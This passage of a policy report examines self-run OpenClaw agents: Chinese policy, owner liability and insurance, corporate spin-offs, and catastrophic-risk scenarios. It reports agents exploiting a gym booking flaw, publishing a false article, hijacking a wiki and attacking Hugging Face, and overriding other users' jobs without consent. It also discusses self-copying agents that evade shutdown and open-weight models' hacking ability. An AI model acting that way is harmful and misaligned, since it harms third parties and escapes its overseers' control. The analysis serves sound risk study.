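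The public warnings are better documented. Tom's Hardware reported in *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* that China's industry ministry had published security guidelines for OpenClaw through its vulnerability database, and that the central bank had separately warned about AI in finance.

At the same time, local governments were competing to attract OpenClaw users. On 7 March, the Longgang district of Shenzhen published a draft package of ten measures for developers and solo entrepreneurs, including free installation help for eligible developers. Longgang Media Convergence Group's *Longgang helps global AI developers launch at 'zero cost'* (2026) called the package the "Lobster 10", after OpenClaw's logo. Companies that contributed important code or skills could receive up to 2 million yuan, about $289,000, according to Yicai's *China's Shenzhen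 District, Wuxi Hi-Tech Zone Seek to Tap OpenClaw AI Popularity*. Wuxi's high-tech zone followed with 12 measures. In *China's OpenClaw push*, the consultant Cheng (2026) counted draft subsidies from six districts within a single week, the largest worth up to 20 million yuan per recipient.

The Standard's *China's Shenzhen backs OpenClaw AI with subsidies despite Beijing's security concerns* also described a free installation session run by the technology company Tencent, where the crowd ranged from children to retirees. Shenzhen also had an AI "digital employee" nicknamed "Government Lobster". According to Shenzhen Government Online, it runs within the government's external network and uses its existing cloud security.

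These policies are less contradictory than they look. Although the government has extensive powers over the internet, it restricted its own institutions and mostly encouraged individuals. The reported bans cover workplaces the state controls, where it acted much as a cautious corporate buyer would. The central government gave everyone else advice. *China's OpenClaw boom* found no unified central policy that spring and suggested that the authorities were tacitly allowing local experiments. The subsidies partly targeted "one-person companies", which have no security department to refuse an installation.

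*OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that by September the excitement had faded and the United States had more OpenClaw installations than China. The restrictions may have had little to do with this, since interest also fell in countries that had none.

### Owners who cannot pay

The threat of damages may not change what an owner does, even where the law clearly makes the owner liable. One reason is the judgment-proof problem, which the economist Steven Shavell analysed in a 1986 article. People who could not pay for the harm they might cause take too little care, do risky things too often, and have little reason to buy liability insurance.

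The hypothetical owner from earlier gains $60 a month from an agent that has a 1 per cent chance each month of doing $10,000 of harm to a stranger, so the expected harm is $100 a month. If he has only $5,000, he expects to pay at most $50 a month (0.01 × $5,000), even if every victim finds him and wins. He still gains $10 a month by running the agent, so being certain he would be found does not deter him.

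An owner who can pay the full $10,000 is deterred only if the chance of being held liable, *q*, is above 60 per cent, because the owner expects to pay *q* × $100 a month and that must exceed $60. For an owner with only $7,500, the chance must be above 80 per cent. Below $6,000, even certain liability would not deter the owner.

The owner of an agent that causes harm is unlikely to pay in anywhere near 60 per cent of cases. The victim has to notice that an agent caused the harm, find out whose it was, decide to sue, and win. If each step succeeded 85 per cent of the time, the owner would pay in only 52 per cent of cases (0.85⁴). A claim can fail just because the victim cannot identify the owner. An American victim can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order a platform to hand over account details, but this costs money and the details may be false.

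The problem is in some ways less severe than the example implies. Courts can often order payments from future wages, so a young owner with $5,000 in the bank may have much more than that to lose. A lawsuit is also unpleasant and takes time, whoever wins. But American bankruptcy law lets many people clear debts that arise from carelessness, though not from wilful and malicious injury, and the law also protects some property from creditors. An owner with a good income therefore has reason to be careful about a $10,000 loss but not much extra reason to worry about one of $10 million, because the owner would run out of money long before paying that much.

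### What personal insurance covers

Liability insurance could pay victims when the owner can't. Many people already have some through their home insurance. The standard American homeowners form, which many insurers adapt, covers claims for bodily injury and damage to tangible property caused by an accident, anywhere in the world. It excludes harm that the insured person expected or intended, and most harm connected with a business.

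If an agent with access to smart-home devices left a valve open and flooded the flat below, the standard policy would probably cover the neighbour's claim. It probably would not cover a claim over a false article, because damage to reputation is neither bodily injury nor property damage. It may not cover deleted files either, if they don't count as tangible property. The policy is therefore best suited to physical damage, but no known case of a self-run agent harming an outsider has involved any.

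Owners can often buy an extension for what insurers call "personal injury", which includes libel and invasion of privacy. Umbrella policies, which add a higher limit on top of home and car insurance, often include it. These extensions usually exclude statements the insured person knew were false. An owner who never reads what an agent publishes may therefore have a better claim to cover than one who reads a false article and leaves it up, which is an unfortunate incentive not to check.

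In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in commercial general liability insurance, which businesses buy. Insurers were worried about claims over companies' products, services and advertising. The exclusions don't change homeowners policies, which generally don't mention AI. Insurers call this silent cover, because the policy neither explicitly covers AI risks nor excludes them.

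A hobbyist may therefore have broader cover for an agent than a small company does. A plumber whose agent sends quotes could be covered by neither policy, since the home policy excludes business activities and the business policy may exclude generative AI.

Silent cover can compensate a victim, but it gives an owner no incentive to be careful. Home insurers base premiums on things like the roof and the burglar alarm, but they generally don't ask whether a customer runs an agent or has switched on approvals, so neither affects the premium. If anything, an insured owner has slightly less to fear from a claim. If claims became common, insurers would probably start to ask about agents, or add the exclusions they already use for businesses.

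Several insurers also sell personal cyber insurance, which mainly covers the policyholder's own losses, such as those from online fraud, extortion or restoring a computer after an attack. No insurer seems to offer a policy specifically for the harm that a hobbyist's agent does to other people. Such a policy would be hard to price, because nobody knows how often this harm occurs, and few owners would buy it while they expect to avoid paying for the harm.

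### Would strict liability or compulsory insurance help?

Legislators could make owners strictly liable, so that owners pay for any harm their agents cause, however careful the owners were. California already holds dog owners strictly liable for bites. A victim would no longer have to argue about what the owner should have foreseen, which would help the person whose gym booking Andrew's agent cancelled. Strict liability would also discourage owners from running agents that do more harm than good even when set up carefully.

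But Shavell showed that strict liability can give people with few assets less reason to take care than negligence does. Suppose a setting costs the invented owner $30 a month in interruptions and halves the risk to the stranger, and courts regard using it as reasonable care. Under strict liability, the setting cuts the expected monthly payment of an owner with $5,000 from $50 to $25. That saving is less than the $30 cost, so he leaves the setting off. Under negligence, a careful owner owes nothing even if the harm occurs, so the setting saves him the full $50 and he switches it on. The expected harm then falls from $100 to $50 a month. The stranger is no better off on average, however, because he would have recovered half of his loss under strict liability and recovers nothing under negligence.

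A wealthier owner who can pay in full switches the setting on under either rule if the courts always identify him. Under negligence, he then keeps running the agent because he gains $30 a month, although it still does $50 of expected harm. Under strict liability he would have to pay that $50, so he stops. Strict liability therefore works better for owners with money, and negligence works better for owners without much. Neither works if nobody can identify the owner, which is usually harder with an agent than with a dog.

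Compulsory insurance deals with the shortage of money directly. If the hypothetical owner had to buy cover for the full $10,000, a fair premium would be $100 a month. That is more than the $60 a month the agent is worth to him, so it would no longer be worth running. The setting described earlier removes both his own risk and the stranger's for $30 a month. If the insurer could confirm that it was on, the premium would fall almost to zero and he could run the agent safely for a gain of $50 a month, so he would now have a reason to use the setting.

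This only works if the insurer can check the setting. OpenClaw's security audit command could supply some evidence, but the owner controls the machine that runs it. If insurers can't tell careful owners from careless ones, they have to charge both the same, and careful owners either subsidize the careless ones or give up their agents.

The government would also have to find owners who don't buy insurance. An uninsured owner who leaves the setting off and never expects to pay a victim gains $60 a month, only $10 more than the insured owner. A fine of $1,000 would cancel out that advantage if the authorities caught 1 per cent of uninsured owners each month. If they caught one in 10,000, the fine would have to be $100,000. An owner with $5,000 could not pay that, so the judgment-proof problem would apply to the fine as well.

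Agents have no equivalent of a car's number plate, which police can check against a list of insurance policies. A public register of everyone who runs an agent at home would be intrusive and easy to evade. Model providers could ask customers for proof of insurance before accepting requests from an agent framework, but this would miss owners who run models at home, and providers that did not ask would gain customers.

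Many countries also have a fund that compensates people hit by uninsured or untraced drivers. Insurers usually pay for it and pass the cost on to drivers who buy cover. Article 8(5) of the Product Liability Directive allows a similar scheme for defective products when the liable company is insolvent or no longer exists, preferably without public money. A small charge on API tokens could finance a fund for victims of untraceable agents. The fund would compensate people whom the courts can't help, but it would not make owners more careful, because the owner who caused the harm would contribute no more than anyone else.

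## How do hobbyist agents and company products influence each other?

Companies have started to use the same OpenClaw code that private owners run at home. If these companies insist on safer software, private owners may get it too in the next free update. Hobbyists also influence companies, which can learn from a popular free project what people want from an agent when no purchasing department has to approve it.

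### OpenAI hires Steinberger

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on 15 February 2026 that OpenClaw's developer, Peter Steinberger, was joining the company. Mijares Torres (2026) reported in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* that OpenClaw would move to a foundation as an open-source project with OpenAI's continued support. Altman expected Steinberger's work on personal agents to soon become a core part of OpenAI's products, according to The Decoder's *OpenClaw developer Peter Steinberger joins OpenAI to build AI agents*.

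Fortune (2026) reported that Steinberger was losing up to $10,000 a month on the server, that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had also approached him, and that he chose OpenAI for its "latest toys". In a blog post quoted in *OpenClaw and OpenAI* (2026), he wrote that he next wanted to build an agent "even my mum can use", and that this would take much more thought about safety. He had told Bloomberg that OpenClaw was for technically skilled people who understood the risk. A company that wants to sell an agent to everyone can't assume its users have that skill or understanding, so a mass consumer market may create some pressure for safety even without institutional buyers.

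### Who pays for the foundation

The OpenClaw Foundation started work in July as an American non-profit. In its launch announcement, OpenClaw named ten full-time staff and four major donors: the University of Michigan, OpenAI, Offline Holdings and Lobster Computer Company. It said the university gave the most, but not how much each donor had given. Dave Morin chairs the foundation, according to AI Engineer, but Steinberger still makes the technical decisions.

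OpenAI also lets the project use its models, has supplied a tool for finding security flaws, and has set up a team called Claw Labs, led by Steinberger, to work on improvements that both OpenAI and the project can use. An OpenAI employee therefore makes the final decisions on OpenClaw's code. The foundation wants to be "the Switzerland of AI", open to every model and laboratory, and so far OpenClaw's installer checks for Claude subscriptions as well as ChatGPT ones. If OpenAI started to favour its own products, the MIT licence would let anyone copy the code and continue the project without OpenAI.

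This arrangement gives OpenClaw a sponsor with corporate customers and a reputation to protect, both of which Steinberger lacked when he worked alone. OpenAI's help with security flaws benefits every owner who installs the updates, but it has not led to stricter defaults.

### Which products came from OpenClaw?

Microsoft Scout is the clearest link between hobbyist agents and company products. When Microsoft (2026) announced this work assistant on 2 June, it said that OpenClaw's technology powered it. Scout runs in the background, arranging meetings, preparing documents and looking for stalled decisions without waiting for a prompt each time.

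Omar Shahine, a long-time Microsoft employee, built an OpenClaw assistant called Lobster in his spare time to handle his family's travel and reminders. He split it into three agents with different permissions, and eight weeks later he had nine running all the time. He showed Lobster to colleagues, and Microsoft then put him in charge of bringing OpenClaw to its office software. Meanwhile, another employee, Jakob Werner, had built a desktop agent inspired by OpenClaw. It was known internally as "Clawpilot", and thousands of staff downloaded it within a couple of weeks.

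Shahine worked on both Lobster and Scout, so comparing them shows which controls are added for an institutional buyer. At home, he decided what Lobster could do. Scout has its own account in the customer's staff directory so that administrators can trace its actions. It can reach only the resources and destinations the customer has approved, and customers can require a person to approve sensitive actions. Microsoft also treats the agent's container as untrusted and keeps passwords and policy outside it. To try the experimental release, an organisation has to join a preview programme and set a policy for its staff's devices.

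Nvidia's NemoClaw also builds openly on OpenClaw. It installs OpenClaw with Nvidia's open-weight models and a sandbox. According to NVIDIA's *What Is the Simplest Way to Add Privacy and Security Controls* (2026), the agent can contact only listed internet addresses and write to only two folders. The sandbox blocks attempts to reach any other address and asks the operator about them. The foundation says that industrial software companies such as Siemens and Cadence are building on NemoClaw. Individuals can run it too, and those who choose it over plain OpenClaw start with strict limits on their agents.

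The link is less certain for other products. TechSpot's *OpenClaw 2.0 lands with an easier setup and a rebuilt browser app* (2026) says that rivals "absorbed the blueprint", and names ChatGPT Work and Claude Cowork alongside Scout. Altman's announcement makes it likely that OpenClaw influenced OpenAI's products, but it doesn't show which features of ChatGPT Work came from OpenClaw. The main evidence that OpenClaw influenced Anthropic is Steinberger's own complaint that the company had copied popular features. Anthropic released a preview of Cowork in mid-January 2026, about two weeks before OpenClaw became famous, so the basic product can't have been a response to OpenClaw's popularity.

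Thurrott's *Build 2026* (2026) found Google's Gemini Spark very similar to Scout but mentions OpenClaw only as the basis for Scout, so Google may have arrived at the same design independently. The evidence that OpenClaw influenced Meta is indirect. Cisco (2026) mentions that Zuckerberg reportedly tried OpenClaw, and ClawBeat's *OpenClaw at one* (2026) lists an interview with the foundation's chief architect under a headline that calls the project "Meta's muse". That headline is not a statement by Meta, which had already bought the agent company Manus for billions of dollars.

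### Bans at work

While some companies were copying OpenClaw, others restricted their employees' use of it. In January 2026, Jason Grad, who runs a technology start-up, warned his 20 employees to keep it off company hardware and away from work-linked accounts, calling it "unvetted and high-risk". A Meta executive told his team they could lose their jobs if they put it on their regular work laptops. Both examples come from a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use*.

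Later accounts describe a broader ban. OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans*, an AI-generated summary in a database of AI incidents, reports that Meta banned the software outright. The security firm Adversa AI says Google and the South Korean internet company Naver banned it too. These companies may well have done so, but one manager's warning to one team is weaker evidence than a company-wide rule.

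A company can threaten an employee with dismissal, which nobody can do to a hobbyist, but it has to find the software first. The survey finding that 82 per cent of organisations had discovered unapproved agents suggests that many employees don't ask permission. However, the survey covered agents of all kinds, and there is no count of people who kept using OpenClaw after a ban.

Adversa AI compares the bans with early bans on ChatGPT, which employees got around until most organisations adopted similar tools. It recommends a security strategy instead of a ban, and it has a commercial interest in that advice because it sells security. But Microsoft's experience fits the comparison. Its employees wanted an agent of this kind, and the company gave them one it could control.

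Organisations had good technical reasons to refuse the original program. The United Nations University points out that OpenClaw's developers designed it for one user. By default, it put all direct conversations into one shared context. This does little harm on a home computer with one owner, but if two colleagues used the same installation, one could see the other's conversation history, files and passwords for online services.

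### Did businesses ask for the team features?

OpenClaw 2.0 came out at the end of August with shared sessions, roles, stronger sandboxing and better records. Franzen (2026), in *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding*, describes it as a move from a personal agent towards something an organisation could provide to its employees. In their release post, however, OpenClaw's developers say they added shared sessions because they were using agents to build the new version and could not hand work to a colleague without losing what the agent already knew. They expect families to use the feature too.

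Business demand explains other features better. Microsoft said in June that it was contributing the policy checks. The foundation also credits Atlassian, a workplace software company, and other business partners with pressing for improvements to auditing, identity and password handling.

To use the policy checks, an administrator writes a file of rules, for example that agents may not use Telegram or must always run in a sandbox. A command then compares this file with OpenClaw's settings and lists any that break the rules. According to a June version of OpenClaw's *Policy*, which calls the feature an "enterprise conformance layer", the checks do not stop a tool call while the agent is running, and they do not cover the separate file that records which commands the owner has approved. An auditor can use the result as evidence of how somebody configured the agent, but can learn little from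 it about what the agent did. A fresh installation would fail a rule that requires a sandbox, because a missing sandbox setting counts as "off".

The team features come with the ordinary download, according to OpenClaw's *Team setup*, but private owners get only some of the protection by default.

| Feature | Where the demand came from | What a private owner gets by default |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared sessions | The developers' own team | Available, but of little use to someone living alone |
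| Roles | Not stated; any group that shares an agent could need them | Off |
| Policy checks | Microsoft, for organisations | Off until the owner enables a plug-in |
| Hiding passwords from the model | Business partners pressed for better handling of passwords | Apparently on, with an optional link to the password manager 1Password |
| Security fixes | Users, researchers and partners, including Tencent, which supplies full-time staff | Included in updates |

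The last two rows are the best evidence that companies make home agents safer. When OpenClaw 2.0 asks for a password, it keeps the password out of the chat history and the model's prompt, so an attacker has fewer places to steal it from. Other people benefit indirectly, because a criminal who takes over an agent can use it against them.

Strangers benefit more directly from a default for group chats. The agent answers only in groups its owner has listed, and only when somebody mentions it, so it doesn't constantly interrupt the other members. But most of the new controls limit who can give the agent orders or see its data. A company needs these controls because its staff share the agent, but the controls do little to protect outsiders from an agent with a single owner.

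### Hidden demand

Before OpenClaw, a developer who studied corporate orders would have seen demand for limited, auditable agents. The orders wouldn't have shown what employees wanted, because security staff and lawyers had the final say. OpenClaw let people choose for themselves, and many chose an agent that worked through the night with access to their email. If developers now build for these users, cautious buyers lose some of their influence.

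Most of the evidence for this reading comes from Microsoft. The AI Economy's *How OpenClaw Could Transform Microsoft 365 Copilot* quotes Shahine as writing that "People are hungry for this". He also reported hundreds if not thousands of messages, some from customers who wanted the product as soon as possible. He was promoting that product, but the Clawpilot downloads are harder to dismiss because they came before the product was on sale.

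Scout is also evidence against the idea that this demand weakens the constraint. Microsoft gave its customers an agent that acts without being asked, but added the controls they expect. Werner said the team wanted to contain the risks without restricting the possibilities "down to nothing". Corporate buyers seem to have accepted more autonomy in exchange for more supervision. Showing that buyers had become less cautious would require comparing the controls they demanded before and after OpenClaw, and no such comparison exists.

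### Constraints that arrive later

Market pressure may also reach hobby projects once they succeed. *OpenClaw Struggles to Grow Up After Overnight Success* (Osawa and Drew) describes a choice between remaining an experimental project for hackers and becoming a tool that companies can rely on. The OpenClaw Foundation has since set up a council on enterprise deployment, and on 9 September Red Hat, which sells open-source software to businesses, announced its sponsorship of the foundation. *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation to advance an open future* (Watt, 2026) lists the aims as enterprise readiness, governance and security. AutoGPT also became a business platform after its initial popularity faded.

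These examples show that successful projects try to attract companies, but market constraints have mostly taken the form of optional settings. The developers can add a setting to satisfy a bank and leave it off for hobbyists, so they don't have to choose between them. The foundation still promises private owners "Your agent, your machine, your rules."

OpenClaw could probably tighten its defaults without losing most of its users, though its developers may fear driving hobbyists away. TechSpot mentions lighter copies of OpenClaw, such as zeroclaw and goclaw, and reports that Reddit users often recommend Hermes to newcomers. But Hermes already asks for approval before running certain risky commands, and its use has grown quickly, so hobbyists evidently tolerate some restrictions if they like the rest of the program.

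Better data would help decide between these readings, but there seem to be no public figures for Scout's users or revenue. American charities have to publish an annual tax return, which should eventually show the foundation's total income but not what each company gave. The foundation claimed in July that 4.5 million "new claws" were appearing every week. At that rate there would be more than 100 million within six months, far more than any plausible number of owners, so the foundation was probably counting downloads or temporary copies.

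The share of installations that belong to businesses is also unknown, as is the share of private owners who have turned on a sandbox, approvals or the policy checks.

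## Could self-run agents cause harm on a very large scale?

The known cases of harm to outsiders are small: a hostile article, a lost place in a gym queue, and some unwanted messages. Much larger harm could occur if one owner gave a very capable model a harmful or careless goal, if many agents failed at the same time, or if agents kept running after their owners stopped paying attention.

### One owner with a very capable model

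Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without a provider watching, so it matters how capable these models are. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many tests into one index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. On average, that date was four months earlier. This rule favoured open-weight models, which counted as level if they scored higher in just 5 per cent of resampled versions of the data. When Epoch AI required a higher score outright, the lag grew to six months.

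Government testers have made their own comparisons. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* in 2026, and Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports an earlier CAISI result. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, measures only hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a newer estimate of the same kind.

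| Published | Source | Ability | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | 3 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI, through Digital Watch | General (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| July 2026 | CAISI | General (GLM-5.2) | About 6 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | Hacking (GLM-5.2) | About 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
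| October 2026 | Epoch AI | Hacking (GLM-5.3) | 6 to 7 months |

These figures show no clear trend. AISI's estimate for hacking fell from 6 to 10 months in 2025, while Epoch AI's general estimate rose slightly.

Most of these numbers probably understate the lag in practical ability, because open-weight models tend to do worse on tests their developers have not seen. On a public programming test, GLM-5.2 scored 75 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87. On an unpublished test that CAISI wrote, they scored 42 and 61. Closed developers also keep some of their strongest models private, so the public comparisons leave them out.

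The same ability takes longer to reach a home computer. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best ones from 6 to 12 months earlier, though it thought the real delay might be somewhat longer. According to the community article *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), the score of the best open-weight model that fits on Apple's largest laptop rose from 10 to 47 on one index between May 2024 and May 2026, while the laptop's maximum memory stayed the same. But those scores are for the full-size models, and the compressed copies that fit on a laptop do a little worse. They also slow down by a third to a half once a prompt passes about 10,000 tokens, and agents' prompts are often much longer.

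In AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman, the founder of a local-AI company, gives a less optimistic forecast than Epoch AI's. He expects a single gaming card to run a model that matches GLM-5.2 in late 2027. GLM-5.2 was about level with the best closed model of December 2025, so the delay would be about two years. Osman calls his forecast conservative.

When open-weight models lag behind closed ones, defenders have time to prepare, but even a long lag only delays the spread of a dangerous ability. If a closed model gains such an ability in January and open-weight models follow seven months later, the provider has until August to check requests, close accounts or withdraw the model. Software companies can use the model during that time to find and repair their own flaws. From August, anyone can download an equivalent model, and nobody can recall it.

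Security fixes also have to reach users in time. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. This cost about $1,000 for each of six releases. Many hobbyists could afford that, although Epoch AI's researchers presumably had skills that most hobbyists lack.

The two government institutes tested another open-weight model, Kimi K3, on a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. The institutes conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, poorly defended business networks by itself if someone directs it and provides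 initial access. The simulated network had no defenders and was built to be breakable, so a real one would usually be harder to attack.

Neither price nor the models' refusals would stop an owner for long. AISI estimated that one long attempt at such an attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking but none of ten tasks that involved building an attack step by step.

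In all these tests, somebody told the model to attack, so the results are less informative about careless owners. One man only wanted to move up a waiting list at his gym, but his agent exploited a flaw in the booking software. A more capable agent with an equally casual goal could find flaws in more important systems. Hacking tests also do not measure other dangers. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models did, but it did not check whether the answers were correct.

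### Many agents failing together

Suppose there are 300,000 agents and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of making a harmful mistake, independently of the others. Together they make about 30 mistakes a day, and almost always between 15 and 45. Platforms and courts can adapt to a steady flow of cases.

Now suppose the mistake comes from a fault that all the agents share, which has the same 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring on any day. The average is still 30 mistakes a day, but nearly every day passes without any, and about once in 27 years all 300,000 agents make the mistake at once. Years without trouble would then be poor evidence of safety. An insurer would also struggle to cover the risk, because all its customers would claim at the same time.

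Self-run agents share several things that could cause such a failure, including their models. StepFun alone supplied about 29 per cent of the tokens that OpenClaw used on OpenRouter in early December, so a weakness in its models could affect a large share of those agents. A faulty OpenClaw update could reach even more, though owners who are slow to update would be safer. The failure could also come from a skill that thousands of people use, or from a website that gives every agent the same instructions, as Moltbook did.

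Agents running on the same model may also make the same choice even when none of them malfunctions. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents chose which resource to request and could complete up to eight jobs between them. Groups using a model called Sol completed 6.00 jobs on average. The average rose to 7.25 when each agent also received a different number, but fell to 5.12 when all nine received the same number. The different numbers hardly changed how often agents requested the most popular resource overall, but they stopped whole groups from requesting it at the same time. They did not help agents running on Anthropic's Haiku, which all picked the same resource every time.

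Home agents have different memories and personality files, so they may behave less alike than laboratory agents given identical prompts. But agents that serve different people have other problems. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent that served every user with teams in which each user had a separate agent. It tested five models on 77 scenarios in four settings. The table gives results for two Claude models when the separate agents could message each other.

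| Setting | Measure | Opus 5: one agent, separate agents | Sonnet 5: one agent, separate agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 to 16 researchers share a budget of tokens | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64%, 30% | 32%, 12% |
| Four programmers share testing machines before a deadline | Value of accepted changes, as a share of the best possible | 92%, 81% | 93%, 78% |
| Urgent patients need appointments at a fully booked clinic | Patient booked in time and the displaced patient rebooked | 84.3%, 70.5% | 74.2%, 65.3% |
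| 4 to 16 people share a food order or a booking | One person's explicit request honoured | About twice as often with one agent | About twice as often with one agent |

Much of the damage came from agents that did nothing. As the teams of researchers' agents grew from four to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 to 10 per cent. GPT and Qwen agents had the opposite problem, stopping or shrinking other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Opus 5 agents never did this. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so the group's best result was sometimes one its members would not have accepted.

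Letting agents message each other did not reliably help. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents had an 81 per cent success rate when they could not message each other and 69.5 per cent when they could. In the shared orders, the person's request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but often too late for the model to take it into account. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders with a check that blocked the purchase until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 honoured the request in 73 per cent of these reruns, compared with 46 per cent of reruns without the check. A delivery company or booking site could add a check like this without any owner's help. Better instructions also raised the success rate of Opus 5's clinic teams to 95 per cent, higher than the single agent's rate, but when strangers run agents at home, nobody is there to give all the agents the same instructions.

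The losses in this study were missed appointments and unfinished work, which are far less serious than a catastrophe. Paliskara and colleagues built the scenarios so that users' wishes conflicted, so the results can't show how often real agents interfere with each other. The largest team had 52 agents, and no owners were present to notice a problem and step in. The study also didn't test what happens when thousands of agents receive the same bad update, which a simulation of a few dozen agents could hardly reproduce.

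### Agents that nobody attends to

An agent needs money, computing power and accounts to keep running. An ordinary self-run agent gets all of these from its owner, and it can keep running long after the owner loses interest. Idle heartbeats on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost $4.32 a month in the earlier example, so a forgotten prepaid balance of $50 would last almost a year if the agent's machine stayed on. If the model runs on the owner's own hardware, there is no balance to run out. A forgotten agent may do nothing more than check an inbox, but nobody installs its security fixes, and an attacker who takes it over may go unnoticed.

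A more serious possibility is an agent that no longer needs an owner. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) defines such an agent as one that works without human oversight, obtains and spends enough resources to sustain itself, can move or copy itself so that no single party can easily shut it down, and adapts when conditions change. A forgotten OpenClaw agent meets the first condition but usually not the others, because it stops when its owner's card expires or the hosting company closes the account.

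In August 2025, *The AI Risk Spectrum* concluded that models could do many of the individual tasks involved in copying themselves, but failed at long, multi-step tasks and could not reliably set up working copies. It cited a test in which GPT-5 completed half of the software tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours and 17 minutes. It estimated that self-copying would require the ability to complete tasks that take weeks.

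That evidence is out of date. METR, which tests AI models, found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks, and that this figure doubles about every 3.6 months. If that continued, models would reach two working weeks, or 80 hours, in about six months. The extrapolation is rough, because the estimate of "weeks" was a guess and an agent that succeeds half the time would often fail to survive. But models are quickly gaining the ability they lacked in 2025.

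Other obstacles don't depend on the model's ability. An agent that supports itself has to earn money from someone, make payments through someone and run on someone's machines, and any of them can refuse. There seems to be no documented case of a self-run agent that has managed all this. *The AI Risk Spectrum* argues that if one did, the copies best at earning money and avoiding detection would multiply fastest, even if nobody had designed them to.

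### How much do hobbyists matter?

One view is that the most serious risk comes from the companies that develop AI, and that hobbyists matter little by comparison. Developers have the strongest models, including unreleased ones, and enough computing power to run huge numbers of agents at once. The largest known incidents also involved developers' agents. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki earlier in the year, and that another group launched cyberattacks on the company Hugging Face in July. OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident only after Reuters reported it. No hobbyist's agent is known to have done anything on that scale.

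Few people seem to have publicly argued for this whole view, including the part about hobbyists. The members of the European Parliament quoted in *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (Benton, 2026) come close. They want the EU's AI Office to "use its new powers" against the risks of agents instead of relying on companies to report themselves. But they are asking for supervision of developers, which doesn't commit them to any opinion about private owners.

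This view would be much weaker if one person with a downloaded model did damage comparable to the Hugging Face attack. It would also weaken if the lag shrank to a few weeks, or if harm depended more on the number of unsupervised agents than on the strength of the best model.

The opposing view is that wide access leaves no one able to refuse the user. A provider can refuse a request, and a company's security staff can refuse an installation, but neither can stop a person who runs a downloaded model at home. If enough people own such models, the outcome depends on the most reckless owner rather than the typical one. AISI supports an important part of this argument, warning that releasing the weights of a dangerous model creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", though it also credits open-weight models with real benefits, such as privacy and independent safety research.

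The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a dispute over this in August. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a defence that stops one attack can stop millions more. His company had used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents, a good example of how open models can help defenders. Papadatos, a critic of open-weight releases, calls Delangue's claim overstated and thinks the industry should not open-source dangerous capabilities. He believes attackers move faster than defenders because a ransomware gang can change tactics within a week and a hospital cannot.

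The fear of wide access would be less justified if many people had capable open-weight models for a long time and no large harm followed. The models that worried the testers have been available only since the summer, so a few months without large harm prove little. Delangue's case would also be stronger if defenders could regularly show that they had repaired the relevant flaws before each new ability reached the public.

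Some invented numbers show where the disagreement lies. Suppose 300,000 owners each have a one-in-a-million chance per year of attempting something catastrophic, whether on purpose or through recklessness. That makes an average of 0.3 attempts a year. If five leading developers each have a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of causing a catastrophe, together they cause an average of 0.005 a year. The owners are then the larger danger only if more than one in 60 of their attempts succeeds (0.005 ÷ 0.3). People who worry mainly about developers expect far fewer successes than that, because an owner has a weaker model, little computing power and better-equipped opponents. Papadatos's argument implies that the success rate will rise, while Delangue's implies that defenders can keep it low.

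We think the developers are the greater danger at present, mainly because their agents have already done more damage. But the success rate for private owners will probably change, because developers decide which models those owners can download. In August Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to strengthen its safeguards, after finding that the model was very good at exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). No outside body had to approve the release. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing such risks covers some closed models but not yet open ones, according to The Next Web.
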